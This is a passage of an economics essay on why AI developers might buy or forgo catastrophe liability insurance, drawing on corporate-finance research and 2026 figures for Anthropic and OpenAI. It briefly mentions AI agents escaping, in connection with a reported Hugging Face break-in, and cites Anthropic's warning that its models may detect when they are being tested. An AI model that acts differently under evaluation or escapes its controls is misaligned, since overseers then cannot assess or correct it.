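Taxes give a developer a much weaker reason to insure. A company can generally deduct either its premiums or its uninsured losses from taxable income, but a very large loss may exceed its income for the year, which delays some of the tax relief. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year, pays tax at 21 per cent, and needs five years to deduct a $10 billion loss. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, the delay costs it about $290 million. If the chance of such a loss is 1 per cent a year, avoiding the delay through insurance saves an average of only about $3 million a year.

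Insurers also handle claims, and Mayers and Smith argued that this service is worth more to a company the more often people sue it. An AI developer facing thousands of small claims over faulty advice might find it useful. The service is worth less for a rare disaster, and it may fail when the developer most needs it. According to Seigfreid's synopsis, an insurer already certain to pay its full limit has little reason to negotiate good settlements. A developer with a $50 million policy and $10 billion of claims would want its own lawyers to handle them.

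Safety advice is a similarly weak reason to buy insurance. Some companies in Main's survey wrote that they turned to insurers for advice when entering a new line of business because insurers had more experience of it, but no insurer has long experience of advanced AI. An outside audit might still find faults that a developer's staff had missed or preferred not to report, but a developer could pay for an audit without buying $10 billion of cover.

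### Reassuring lenders, customers and investors

Developers publish their own safety reports, and outsiders may reasonably doubt how candid those reports are. An insurer that has examined a developer and then risked its own money has less reason to overstate the developer's safety. Main applies this idea from research on banks and other intermediaries to insurance, arguing that when an insurer takes on some of a company's risk, it gives the company's other backers credible information about the company.

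Insurance coverage is better evidence about a company's risk when the insurer has more money at stake. A $50 million policy reveals little about the chance of a $10 billion disaster, because the insurer loses the same $50 million in any accident above that amount. Willingness to cover the full $10 billion would be much better evidence, if the insurer knew how to judge the risk.

Some business customers have already asked AI companies to carry insurance. Flo and Rudolf found that several companies selling AI tools to lawyers would buy a policy immediately, although at least one mainly needed it as a contract formality. A customer that only wants to see a certificate will probably accept a modest limit, so such requirements may lead developers to buy some insurance but not much.

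Shareholders have been less demanding. Anthropic warned them of large uninsured losses but still sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the listing and related private sales raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors might have paid more if Anthropic had been fully insured, but they clearly did not insist on it. Under the irrelevance argument, we would expect this from investors who hold Anthropic as one investment among many.

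Lenders have more reason to care, because a disaster can cost them their money, while in a good year they earn only the agreed interest. Zvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. If its lenders began to worry about accidents, they could require insurance in the next loan contract.

### What large companies do in practice

Main tested some of these theories by asking chief executives. He wrote to the 500 largest US manufacturers and asked how important each of eight motives was in their insurance purchases, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The averages for the 232 companies that replied were:

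| Motive | Average score |
|---|---|
| Protecting the company's liquidity | 4.07 |
| Steadier earnings | 4.02 |
| Safer assets and so cheaper capital | 3.36 |
| Evidence of sound financial management | 2.95 |
| Lower taxes | 2.37 |
| Premiums that are a bargain against expected claims | 2.35 |
| Requirements in bond covenants | 2.25 |
| Better industrial relations through secure jobs | 1.87 |

The top score fits the theory of financial distress, and the low score for taxes fits the small sums involved. The value-based theories are less able to explain why steadier earnings scored almost as high. Main points out that small losses at a huge company are already fairly predictable, so only catastrophic ones should be worth insuring. The survey also left out an obvious motive, the chief executives' own job security, though few of them would have admitted to it anyway.

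Records of actual purchases are better evidence. Terrorism cover is especially useful because terrorist attacks, like AI disasters, are rare, potentially enormous and hard to predict. A US law passed in 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to companies that buy property insurance, but the companies may refuse it. Researchers can therefore compare how much property cover and how much terrorism cover the same company buys.

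*Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2013) uses the broker Marsh's 2007 records on 1,808 large US firms, of which 1,064 (59 per cent) had bought terrorism cover. Firms negotiate price and amount of cover together, which makes it hard to measure how buyers respond to price. The paper therefore uses price differences that came from insurers' own financial strength, which should not affect how much cover a client wants. Only 141 firms had the necessary data on both client and insurer, so the main estimates of price sensitivity come from a much smaller sample.

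They report that a 10 per cent rise in price led firms to buy 2.1 per cent less property cover and 1.3 per cent less terrorism cover. Their other methods gave falls of 1.9 to 3.6 per cent for property and 1.1 to 2.5 per cent for terrorism. The true falls may be bigger, because their equation measures cover as a share of the value of a firm's insured property. The 2.1 therefore looks more like percentage points than a percentage. The average firm had property cover worth 44 per cent of that value, so a fall of 2.1 points would be nearly 5 per cent of its cover. The same correction gives nearly 4 per cent for terrorism. Even then, firms cut their cover by much less than the price rose.

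Larger firms bought proportionally less of both kinds. In the main estimate, a firm with twice as much insured property as another covered a share about 7 percentage points smaller. The researchers suggest this is because larger firms have property in more places, employ their own risk managers and can borrow more easily after a loss. Krummaker (2019), in *Firm's Demand for Insurance*, reviews the wider research and finds that the size effect appears regularly, while results on several other theories conflict.

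Large companies' ability to self-insure had little effect on how much catastrophe cover they bought. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues measured this ability partly by the solvency ratio, which compares a firm's profit and depreciation with everything it owes. A firm with a ratio 10 per cent higher bought only 0.3 per cent less terrorism cover and 0.1 per cent less property cover. Firms closer to financial trouble therefore bought more, as the theory of distress implies, but only slightly.

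AI developers might not do the same if the price were high enough. The price estimates come from firms that had already bought both kinds of cover, and leave out the 41 per cent that had refused terrorism insurance. Terrorism cover was also very cheap, at an average of 63 cents per $1,000, partly because the federal government had agreed to share the largest losses. A 2 per cent rate on line is $20 per $1,000, about thirty times as much. Most finance directors would accept a 10 per cent rise in a very small premium, but they might well object to a premium of $100 million a year.

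### Rich groups and dependent developers

The motives apply very differently to a technology group with large profits from other businesses and to a developer that relies on investors and lenders:

| Motive | Cash-rich group | Developer dependent on outside finance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding distress | Weak unless the loss reaches many tens of billions | Strong if the loss would frighten off customers or new investors |
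| Saving tax | Close to nothing, since it has enough profit to deduct the loss at once | Small, since it may wait years for tax relief |
| Making sure it invests after a loss | Weak if it has little debt | Stronger the more it has borrowed |
| Protecting its investment budget | Weak, since its other businesses bring in cash | Strong if rivals keep building |
| Claims and safety services | Weak, since it has large legal and security teams | Useful to a start-up, much less so to OpenAI or Anthropic |
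| Reassuring others | Some customers may want a certificate | Customers, lenders and investors may all want cover |

Alphabet, which owns Google, is the clearest example of a rich group. It made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so a $10 billion claim would have taken about five weeks' profit. An insurer's payment would probably not have prevented $6 billion of further losses.

Anthropic is harder to classify because it has both large cash reserves and large spending commitments. In June 2026, before it raised money from its listing, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and on that measure it looks as safe as Alphabet. But it has also agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Zvi quotes. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of it.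 Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Its costs are largely fixed, while its income depends on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company has warned that slow growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default.

A disaster that drove customers away would cost Anthropic both damages and lost revenue. Liability insurance would pay only for the damages.

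OpenAI is still a private company and depends on funding rounds. It was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in late 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that price it could replace $10 billion by selling less than 1 per cent of itself. But investors might withdraw just after an accident, when OpenAI would most need them. They did not withdraw after the Hugging Face break-in, but no one is known to have lost billions from it.

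### Are the largest labs poor customers?

Flo and Rudolf decided not to pursue the leading AI labs as customers. They thought the labs were mostly too big to need outside insurance and knew far more about their own risks than an insurer could. They mainly interviewed companies that build products on AI models, so this view is their own judgement rather than something the labs told them.

The argument from size is convincing for any policy now on sale. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would abandon a new data centre over a $50 million claim. Stulz recommends cash and low debt as protection against risks that are hard to measure, and both also protect against losses that a policy might exclude. The oil company BP reasoned similarly. Krummaker cites a 1993 case study that found BP was better placed than insurers to bear its own largest risks, because those risks exceeded what insurers could cover.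 The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. The company survived, though it suspended its dividend and sold many of its assets.

Self-insurance also costs money. Suppose a developer sets aside $10 billion in government bonds for a disaster, and could have earned 3 percentage points more by spending the money on chips. The reserve costs it $300 million a year, almost twice the $160 million premium. An insurer can provide the same protection for less because its capital backs many unrelated risks. Anthropic already holds more than $10 billion for other purposes, so self-insuring may cost it almost nothing extra, but only if the disaster does not come when it needs that money for its computing bills.

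A $100 billion judgment would threaten even companies as large as Anthropic or OpenAI, and insurance against it could prevent a great deal of financial distress. The value-based theories imply that such companies should bear the first several billion dollars of a loss themselves and buy cover above that. Insurers instead offer limits in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and nothing for the losses that could bankrupt the labs. The labs' weak demand for existing insurance therefore does not show that they would refuse cover for much larger losses at a reasonable price.

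The argument from knowledge is weaker. A lab knows about its near misses, unreleased models and security holes, and an insurer may not. But it is far from certain that the lab knows how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that its models may detect when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The cost of an accident also depends on who sues and how courts rule, and liability insurers have long experience with both.

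Even if a lab knew far more about its own risk than an insurer did, its interest in insurance would depend on what it knew. Suppose an insurer charges every lab $160 million because it thinks each has a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion loss. A lab that privately puts its own chance at 3 per cent has an expected loss of $300 million and should buy. A lab that puts it at 0.2 per cent has an expected loss of $20 million and will probably decline. This adverse selection gives the insurer a reason to raise its price or refuse to sell, so it threatens supply at least as much as demand.

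Still, OpenAI bought $300 million of cover, which was far too little to protect it from financial distress. Its contracts with customers might have required insurance, or it might have thought the price was low for the risk. Its executives and directors may also have wanted cover to protect their careers, which they cannot diversify as shareholders diversify their investments.

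## How managers' pay and attitudes to risk change demand

Unlike a diversified shareholder, a chief executive depends on one company for her job and often keeps much of her savings in its shares. She could lose both in a disaster, so she may want insurance that her shareholders would rather not pay for. She also usually has more say than they do in what the company buys. Economists call this an agency problem because managers act on shareholders' behalf but have interests of their own.

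How much insurance a manager wants also depends on how the company pays her. Many executives receive share options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, called the strike. The holder gains from every rise above the strike. If the shares end up below it, she doesn't use the option, so a collapse costs her no more than a small fall below the strike.

The argument that pay affects how much risk managers take goes back to *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies* (Smith and Stulz, 1985). The paper deals largely with taxes, contracting costs and investment, but later researchers often cite it for its prediction about pay. In Doukas and Mandal's summary, a cautious manager who holds shares will avoid risk, while options make risk more attractive.

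### A policy that shareholders would decline

Suppose a company is worth 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of a loss that would reduce its value to 60. The expected loss is 4, and an insurer offers full cover for 4.5. If we ignore distress costs and taxes, diversified shareholders lose 0.5 on average if the company buys the cover.

Suppose a cautious manager has all her wealth in the company's shares. She has logarithmic utility, so a given percentage change in her wealth matters equally to her however rich she is. Without cover, her expected utility is 0.9 ln 100 + 0.1 ln 60, or about 4.554, the same as she would get from a certain 95.02. She buys cover because it gives her a certain 95.5.

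Another manager is risk-neutral (he cares only about the average outcome) and holds options with a strike price of 90. Without cover, he has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10, so he expects to gain 9. With cover, the company is worth 95.5 and his options are worth 5.5, so he declines the cover.

| | Without cover | With cover | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified shareholder | 96 on average | 95.5 | 4 |
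| Cautious manager with shares | 100 or 60, as good to her as a certain 95.02 | 95.5 | 4.98 |
| Risk-neutral manager with options | 9 on average | 5.5 | 1 |

The policy is a bad deal for the option holder because the premium comes entirely out of his gain, while most of the payout covers the fall from 90 to 60, which costs him nothing.

Options can also make a manager keener to insure. Suppose the cautious manager joined when the company was small and holds options with a strike of 30 instead of shares. The options will be worth 70 in a good year and 30 after a disaster, a bigger percentage fall than the shares' fall from 100 to 60. She would therefore pay up to 5.69 for the cover, more than if she held shares. Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2015), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, note that in theory options can make a manager more or less willing to reduce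 risk, depending on how cautious the manager is and how far the share price is above or below the strike.

Savings outside the company make the cautious manager less willing to pay for insurance. If she had 100 in shares and another 100 in the bank, a disaster would cut her wealth from 200 to 160. She would pay at most 4.41 for the policy, so she would turn it down at 4.5.

A manager who buys the cover may not be wasting her shareholders' money, because she might demand higher pay for working at an uninsured company, and that could cost shareholders more than the insurance. In the example, though, this is true only if she owns a lot of the company. Without insurance, every 100 of shares she holds is worth 96 on average but only 95.02 to her, so the risk costs her 0.98. If she owns 5 per cent of the company, shareholders could compensate her with about 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 they would lose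 on the policy. She would have to own just over half the company before the insurance was cheaper. This argument for buying cover is therefore much stronger for a company mostly owned by its founder than for one run by a hired chief executive.

### What gold and oil companies do

Researchers can rarely see companies' insurance policies, so most have studied hedging instead. A gold miner, for example, can hedge by using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to fix a price now for next year's output.

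In *Who Manages Risk?*, Tufano (1996) compared North American gold-mining companies. Companies protected themselves less against changes in the gold price when their managers held more options, and more when their managers held more shares. He found little support for theories that companies manage risk to increase shareholder value.

Smith and Stulz's argument predicts this, but pay might not be the cause. A cautious board could grant few options and also insist on hedging, and cautious managers might prefer to work for companies that grant few options.

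Later studies did not always agree with Tufano. Géczy, Minton and Schrand (1997) found evidence against the prediction among companies that use currency derivatives. Haushalter (2000) found that oil and gas producers with more option pay hedged a larger share of their output, though he could not calculate how sensitive each manager's options were to the share price. In an early draft of their paper, Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2013) pass on a possible explanation for the currency result. Companies that spend heavily on research also tend to grant more options, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. This problem would be extreme in the same test on AI developers.

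Bakke and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by studying a change in US accounting rules. Until 2005, most companies could grant options without deducting their value from reported profits. A new standard, FAS 123R, required the deduction, and many companies cut back on options. The standard made little difference to companies that had never paid their chief executives in options or had already chosen to deduct them. Bakke and colleagues looked at independent oil and gas producers and compared how hedging changed between 2003 and 2006 at affected and unaffected companies. The rule gave shareholders no new reason to want hedging, so any extra hedging by the affected companies probably came from the change in pay.

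The affected companies had hedged about 23 per cent of their production before the rule, and the change in pay raised that share by 27 percentage points, to about 50 per cent. Their cash flows also became much steadier.

I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The 2013 draft, which used data up to 2007, found an increase about half as large, 13.6 points, in its basic comparison. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu found that the same rule had no effect on companies' research spending, capital spending, debt, cash holdings or overall risk. Bakke and colleagues reply that a company can change its hedges overnight, while investment and borrowing take much longer to adjust. Insurance is closer to hedging in this respect, since most companies renew it every year.

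A gold miner that hedges by fixing its selling price loses the whole gain if gold becomes more expensive, which a manager who holds stock options would particularly regret. A company that buys insurance gives up only the premium. Han and MacMinn (2006), in *Stock Options and the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, argue that a manager paid in options would rather insure pure risks, which can only cause a loss, than hedge with contracts on a share index. They reason that the hedge makes very good outcomes less likely as well as very bad ones, while insurance removes only bad ones.

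He may still prefer doing nothing to insuring. In the example above, insurance raises the chance that the options pay out from 90 to 100 per cent, but the premium cuts the payout by almost half. Still, options probably discourage insurance less than they discourage hedging, so the oil and gas result may overstate how much option pay would reduce an AI developer's demand for cover.

### Managers and insurance policies

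*Agency and Corporate Purchase of Insurance* (Ehling, Kalay and Pant, 2013) examines whether managers who gain more personally from controlling a company buy more insurance to protect those gains. It uses data on the property insurance that 48 US companies bought between 1996 and 2002. The reinsurer Swiss Re supplied the data and also gave one of the researchers financial support.

Nobody can observe those gains directly, so Ehling and colleagues estimated them from the price of a shareholder's vote. A vote should be worth more where whoever controls the company can gain more from that control. An investor can combine options to copy the payoff of a share, but the copy carries no vote, so the difference in price, after an adjustment for dividends, is the value of the vote. In their sample, it averaged 0.14 per cent of the share price, or 14 cents on a $100 share.

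Companies with more valuable votes bought higher limits relative to the property they owned, but the evidence is weak. With only 114 yearly observations, chance alone would produce a relationship this strong about one time in ten. The result was statistically stronger without a variable for taxes, which is somewhat reassuring but also a reason for some suspicion. The measure of a vote's value was also negative for some companies, although a vote cannot be worth less than nothing. The proportion of shares that managers owned, which matters most in Smith and Stulz's argument, had no clear effect.

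These were also property policies. A manager whose factory burns down may keep her job if insurance pays to rebuild it, but liability insurance does less to protect a manager whose carelessness caused the disaster. BP could afford to pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill, and it still replaced its chief executive within six months. Safety work may therefore protect an AI executive's career better than a large policy would, though after a disaster she would find it easier to explain having bought one than having gone without.

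Companies may calculate less than economists assume when they buy insurance. *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?* uses records of directors' and officers' insurance to argue that companies buy out of habit rather than by working out how much risk to keep. An AI developer founded in the past few years would have few such habits, although its finance staff and broker might bring some from elsewhere.

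### Learning the wrong lesson from good luck

A manager who thinks she can predict a risk has less reason to pay someone else to take it. Adam, Fernando and Golubeva (2012), in *Managerial Overconfidence and Corporate Risk Management*, looked for this kind of confidence in 92 North American gold-mining companies. They used an analyst's quarterly surveys of the companies' derivatives from 1989 to 1999 to track the share of expected output each company had hedged.

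They treated large changes in that proportion as speculation. For example, a company that cut its hedge from 60 to 40 per cent of output was probably betting that the gold price would rise. To see whether these bets paid off, they compared the cash each company received from its derivatives with what it would have received from a constant hedge.

Companies speculated more on the gold price after successful bets but did not cut back after losing ones. The bets made almost nothing on average, so the winners had little reason to think they were skilled. Adam and colleagues conclude that managers credited their successes to skill and blamed their failures on bad luck. They inferred this from what the companies did, because they had no direct measure of what managers believed. Still, it is hard to see why a company with no talent for predicting the gold price would otherwise respond to its wins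 and not its losses.

Going without catastrophe insurance could make managers overconfident in the same way, though with less feedback than gold miners, who found out each quarter whether they had been right. An uninsured developer with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, saving the premium each year. Its executives might well conclude that they had judged the risk better than the insurer. But if the true annual chance were 2 per cent, they would still have an 82 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster.

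### Ignoring rare losses

A small error in estimating the chance of a rare loss can decide whether a company insures against it. In the earlier example, cover against a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion claim was worth $180 million a year to a developer's shareholders and cost $160 million. If the developer's managers thought the chance was 0.8 per cent, they would value the cover at $144 million and not buy it.

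Trout describes several ways people misjudge such chances. They often treat a very small chance as zero, so a manager might assume a disaster "won't happen" and see the $160 million as a pure waste. But people sometimes greatly exaggerate very small chances, especially if they are worriers or can easily picture the event. A widely reported accident could therefore increase demand for insurance even if experts learned nothing new about the risk from it.

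He also distinguishes people who underestimate a danger for everyone from optimists, who know the average risk but think they are safer than others. These two groups of managers might react differently to an accident at another company. News of the Hugging Face break-in might correct an executive who thought escapes by AI agents were almost impossible. An optimist could accept that they happen and still think her own laboratory was too careful to have one.

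Most of the studies Trout relies on are about consumers, or do not separate consumers from companies. He cites research that finds the same biases in managers, but says older companies in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to handle rare risks better. Most of the firms in Marsh's records bought terrorism cover, so big companies do not always ignore rare losses, but the cover was cheap and the attacks of 2001 were still easy to remember.

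Even a manager with accurate beliefs may not care about a loss that will probably come after she leaves. If she expects to stay for five years, a disaster with a 1 per cent annual chance has less than a 5 per cent chance of happening while she is there. The premiums would reduce profits by $800 million over those five years. Trout cites a long line of sociological research in which managers resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profits.

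Short tenures can also go with more protection against risk. In Tufano's study of gold mining companies, those whose finance chiefs had been in the job longer managed less of their gold-price risk. Gold prices move every day, so a fall could hurt a new finance chief in her first year. Short tenures may make managers more careful about risks like that and less careful about disasters that come once in a century.

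### Why cautious companies may be the ones that insure

Adverse selection happens only if the most dangerous developers know that they are dangerous. Overconfidence could produce the opposite pattern, which economists call advantageous selection. The people who buy insurance may also be the ones who take precautions, while overconfident people do neither.

Suppose developer A has a 1 per cent chance of the $10 billion claim and knows it. Developer B is careless and has a 3 per cent chance, but its founder thinks the chance is 0.3 per cent. At a premium of $160 million, A buys because the cover is worth $180 million to it. B's founder thinks the cover is worth only $54 million and declines, so the insurer ends up with the safer customer. If B's founder had known the true chance, B would have been more eager to buy than A. Whether the insurer faces adverse or advantageous selection therefore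 depends on how accurately developers estimate their own risk.

If an insurer wrongly expected both developers to buy, it might charge for their average risk of 2 per cent, which would double the premium to $320 million. Developer A would then decline as well, and nobody would be insured.

Advantageous selection is good for the insurer but bad for potential victims, because the developer most likely to harm them is the one without cover. Trout thinks governments will probably have to make AI developers insure, because overconfident companies buy less cover than they should. But he says that advantageous selection weakens a standard argument for compulsory insurance, and that where the pattern is strong, such a rule might simply move money from cautious buyers to overconfident ones. He also warns that researchers have found the pattern among consumers, and that it is unclear whether it applies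 to companies. It may not, because a reckless founder may still buy insurance when a customer or lender demands it, and a careful company with a lot of cash may go without.

### Who makes the decision at AI developers

In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority at Alphabet. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. That same month, he and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

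The statement makes it hard to believe that either man thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible. But it was about the whole industry, and an optimist in Trout's sense could sincerely sign it while thinking his own company was the safe one.

The case that AI founders are overconfident comes from research on founders in general. Trout describes technology founders as unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and cites reviews of studies of entrepreneurs, but no studies of the people who run AI developers. Those people could be typical founders, but some of them started or joined their companies partly because they were worried about AI, which is an unusual motive for starting a business.

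#### Control and pay

Founder control could raise or lower demand. A founder with nearly all her wealth in one company has the same reason to want insurance as the cautious manager in the example, and she has the votes to get it. But she has also chosen to keep her wealth there, when she could perhaps have sold some of her stake. *Walking the Walk*, a study of oil and gas companies, finds that companies with higher insider ownership are more inclined to adjust their hedges to fit their own views of the market. These insiders were betting their own money, which suggests that they believed their predictions. A founder who is equally sure that her model is safe may not want to insure it.

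The effect of equity pay on demand for insurance depends on its terms, such as the strike price of options. An executive who received options when a developer was worth a hundredth of its present value has a strike price far below the current share price, so she has a great deal to lose and good reason to insure. A colleague who joined this year with options near today's price has much less to lose. If Altman still had no equity in OpenAI, his reasons for wanting insurance would have to come from his job, his reputation and his other interests.

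#### Investors and the race to release

Venture investors are unlikely to press companies to buy insurance. A venture fund expects many of its companies to fail and relies on a few enormous successes, so it is already diversified against a disaster at any one of them. Trout argues that venture financing also rewards founders for taking big risks and growing very fast. But a company may still buy insurance when a sale depends on it, as was the case for some of the start-ups that Flo and Rudolf interviewed.

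Competition may reduce demand for insurance more through delay than through the premium. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week, so an annual premium of $160 million would be small by comparison. But if an insurer had to examine each new model before covering it, and Anthropic lost an eighth of a week's revenue while waiting, the delay would cost as much as the year's premium.

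The race to release first may also favour the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk. Suppose the true annual chance that a new kind of agent causes a catastrophe is 1 per cent, and five developers estimate it at 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8 per cent. They are right on average, but the developer with the lowest estimate will probably release first, and it would value the $160 million policy at only $36 million. Trout compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Bidders who repeatedly make this mistake can learn from it, but a developer may get no warning before its first catastrophe.

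#### Going public

Anthropic's stock market listing could weaken its insiders' personal reasons to insure. Once founders and executives can sell shares, they can move some of their wealth out of the company. The buyers of those shares are mostly diversified and have even less reason to want the company to buy cover.

Listing also means that many more shareholders could now sue Anthropic's directors, so the directors will want more directors' and officers' cover, though that would do little for the victims of an accident. Quarterly reporting may make managers more impatient, as Trout's argument about short tenures implies, but Anthropic's premium would be too small a part of its costs for this to matter much.

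### Developers that want more cover

Some developers reportedly want more insurance than anyone will sell them, as OpenAI apparently did in 2025. This is an obvious objection to the psychological explanations, because managers who thought a disaster was impossible would not have sought the insurance.

This is a good reason to reject the idea that OpenAI ignores rare losses, but its executives may still be too optimistic about them. Suppose they thought the chance of the $10 billion claim was 0.5 per cent, and an insurer thought it was 1 per cent. The executives might pay up to $90 million for cover, while the insurer would ask for $160 million. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it wanted cover but could not get it at a reasonable price, and the insurer could truthfully say that OpenAI was not willing to pay for the risk. To tell whether the buyer was too optimistic or the seller too cautious,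 we would need to know how likely the disaster was and what price OpenAI refused, if an insurer ever named one.

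## Why limited assets and expected rescue weaken demand

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so executives who know exactly how likely a disaster is may still have a good reason not to insure against it. If a court orders a developer with $50 billion in assets to pay $500 billion, the developer pays $50 billion and goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the rest. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe.

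*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited assets reduce the demand for insurance. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the possible bill as $30,000. If he bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for damages he would never have had to pay himself.

### Paying for other people's losses

A company with assets A faces a chance p each year of an accident that causes harm H. Without insurance, the company's own expected loss each year is p times the smaller of A and H. An insurer that covers the whole harm must charge at least p times H a year.

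Take a developer with $50 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm:

- its own expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $50 billion, or $50 million a year;
- full cover costs at least 0.1 per cent of $500 billion, or $500 million a year.

Full cover would cost the developer ten times its own expected loss, even with no loading in the price. A smaller policy would help its shareholders only if the limit were more than about $450 billion. With $100 billion of cover, the victims would collect $150 billion instead of $50 billion, but the developer would still be bankrupt.

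Shavell proves that a risk-neutral party in this position never buys cover, even at a fair price. A risk-averse one buys full cover if its assets are above a certain level and none if they are below it. That level depends on how risk-averse the buyer is. For an owner whose utility is the square root of her wealth, the level is H/(2 − p), which is just over $250 billion in this example, so she would go uninsured with $50 billion.

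These results assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm it causes however careful it was. In the same model, nobody buys insurance under a negligence rule, because anyone who takes reasonable care owes nothing. But this assumes that everyone knows what courts will consider reasonable. Shavell notes that cautious parties might buy insurance if they don't know. AI developers have very little idea what a court would expect of them.

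### Why the developer may still insure smaller losses

Shavell's model has only one possible accident, which costs more than the injurer can pay. A real developer could also cause accidents that it can afford, and its shareholders would bear the whole cost of those.

Suppose the same developer also has a 1 per cent chance each year of the $10 billion claim from the earlier examples. Cover for that claim was worth $180 million a year to shareholders and cost $160 million. But an ordinary $10 billion policy would also pay out after the $500 billion disaster. That adds $10 million to the insurer's expected annual payments and, with the same 60 per cent loading, $16 million to the premium. Shareholders gain nothing from the extra $16 million, since the disaster would bankrupt the developer either way. They would still buy the policy, because the total premium of $176 million is slightly less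 than the $180 million the cover is worth to them.

A developer that has limited assets and expects to be rescued would rather have a cheaper policy that excludes the largest disasters. The standard exclusions for war and infrastructure failure may therefore bother it less than expected, even though they leave victims without a source of payment.

### Less reason to be careful

Limited assets also weaken a company's reason to take care. Suppose safety work costing $40 million a year would halve the chance of the $500 billion disaster. The expected harm would fall by $250 million a year, so the work is worth doing. But under strict liability it would save the developer only $25 million a year, half of its $50 million expected loss. A developer that cared only about money would not do it.

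Under a negligence rule, the developer might do the work. If a court accepted it as reasonable care, the developer would owe nothing after an accident and would save the full $50 million. Shavell finds more generally that companies with limited assets take too little care under both rules, but that the problem is less severe under negligence.

Insurance for the full harm could restore the incentive if the insurer could observe the safety work, because it would then cut its fair premium by $250 million. If the insurer could not observe the work, the developer would have even less reason to do it, because the insurer would now bear the loss (moral hazard). A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy such a policy, which is one of the main arguments for making insurance compulsory.

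In Shavell's 1986 model, care takes effort but no money. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that when care costs money, a company at risk of bankruptcy gets it at a discount, because if a disaster happened, that money would have gone to the victims anyway. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepts that this could in theory make a company with few assets too careful, but says the effect matters less when the harm is unlikely. On $40 million of safety work, the discount would be worth about $40,000 if the chance of disaster were 0.1 per cent, and $8 million if it were 20 per cent. Trout notes that the discount applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes them less severe.

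### What happened in Texas

Oil and gas drillers can pollute land and water and then go bankrupt. A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage their own assets couldn't cover, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects. Small firms produced less, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared altogether was high-cost and may have done society more harm than good.

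A law requiring this insurance would have changed very little if small drillers had already been buying it, so the results support Shavell's prediction that companies with few assets go without cover and take too little care. The reason production fell is less clear. Some small firms may have cut back because they now had to pay for the damage they risked, and others because the insurance was expensive.

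The effects were strongest among small drilling firms, so whether leading AI developers would behave similarly depends heavily on whether they are more like the small drillers or the large ones.

### Could AI developers pay $20 billion?

In 2025, Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt AI companies. He chose that figure because he thinks it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company. The largest property and liability policies, which cover airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, and some companies hold several such policies.

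He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay $20 billion, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But that sum, he thought, could easily bankrupt many of the start-ups, whose main assets were software and staff. Mistral, for instance, was worth about $6 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money. xAI looked safer because it had a very large computing centre and Elon Musk's backing, although shareholders such as Musk are not normally liable for a company's damages.

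#### Anthropic

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A $20 billion claim would have taken almost all of it. By 30 September 2026, the company had $131.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic's listing in November added about $79.4 billion to its funds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private share sale to technology companies added $26 billion. Before fees and spending since September, the company should now have about $237 billion. A $20 billion claim would take about a twelfth of that.

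Anthropic could probably pay $100 billion as well. It has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is a broader total than the $450 billion of cloud contracts mentioned earlier. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. If Anthropic paid the damages and that $70 billion with no revenue, it would have about $67 billion left for staff and other costs. Funding the remaining commitments would then be very hard if its customers had left.

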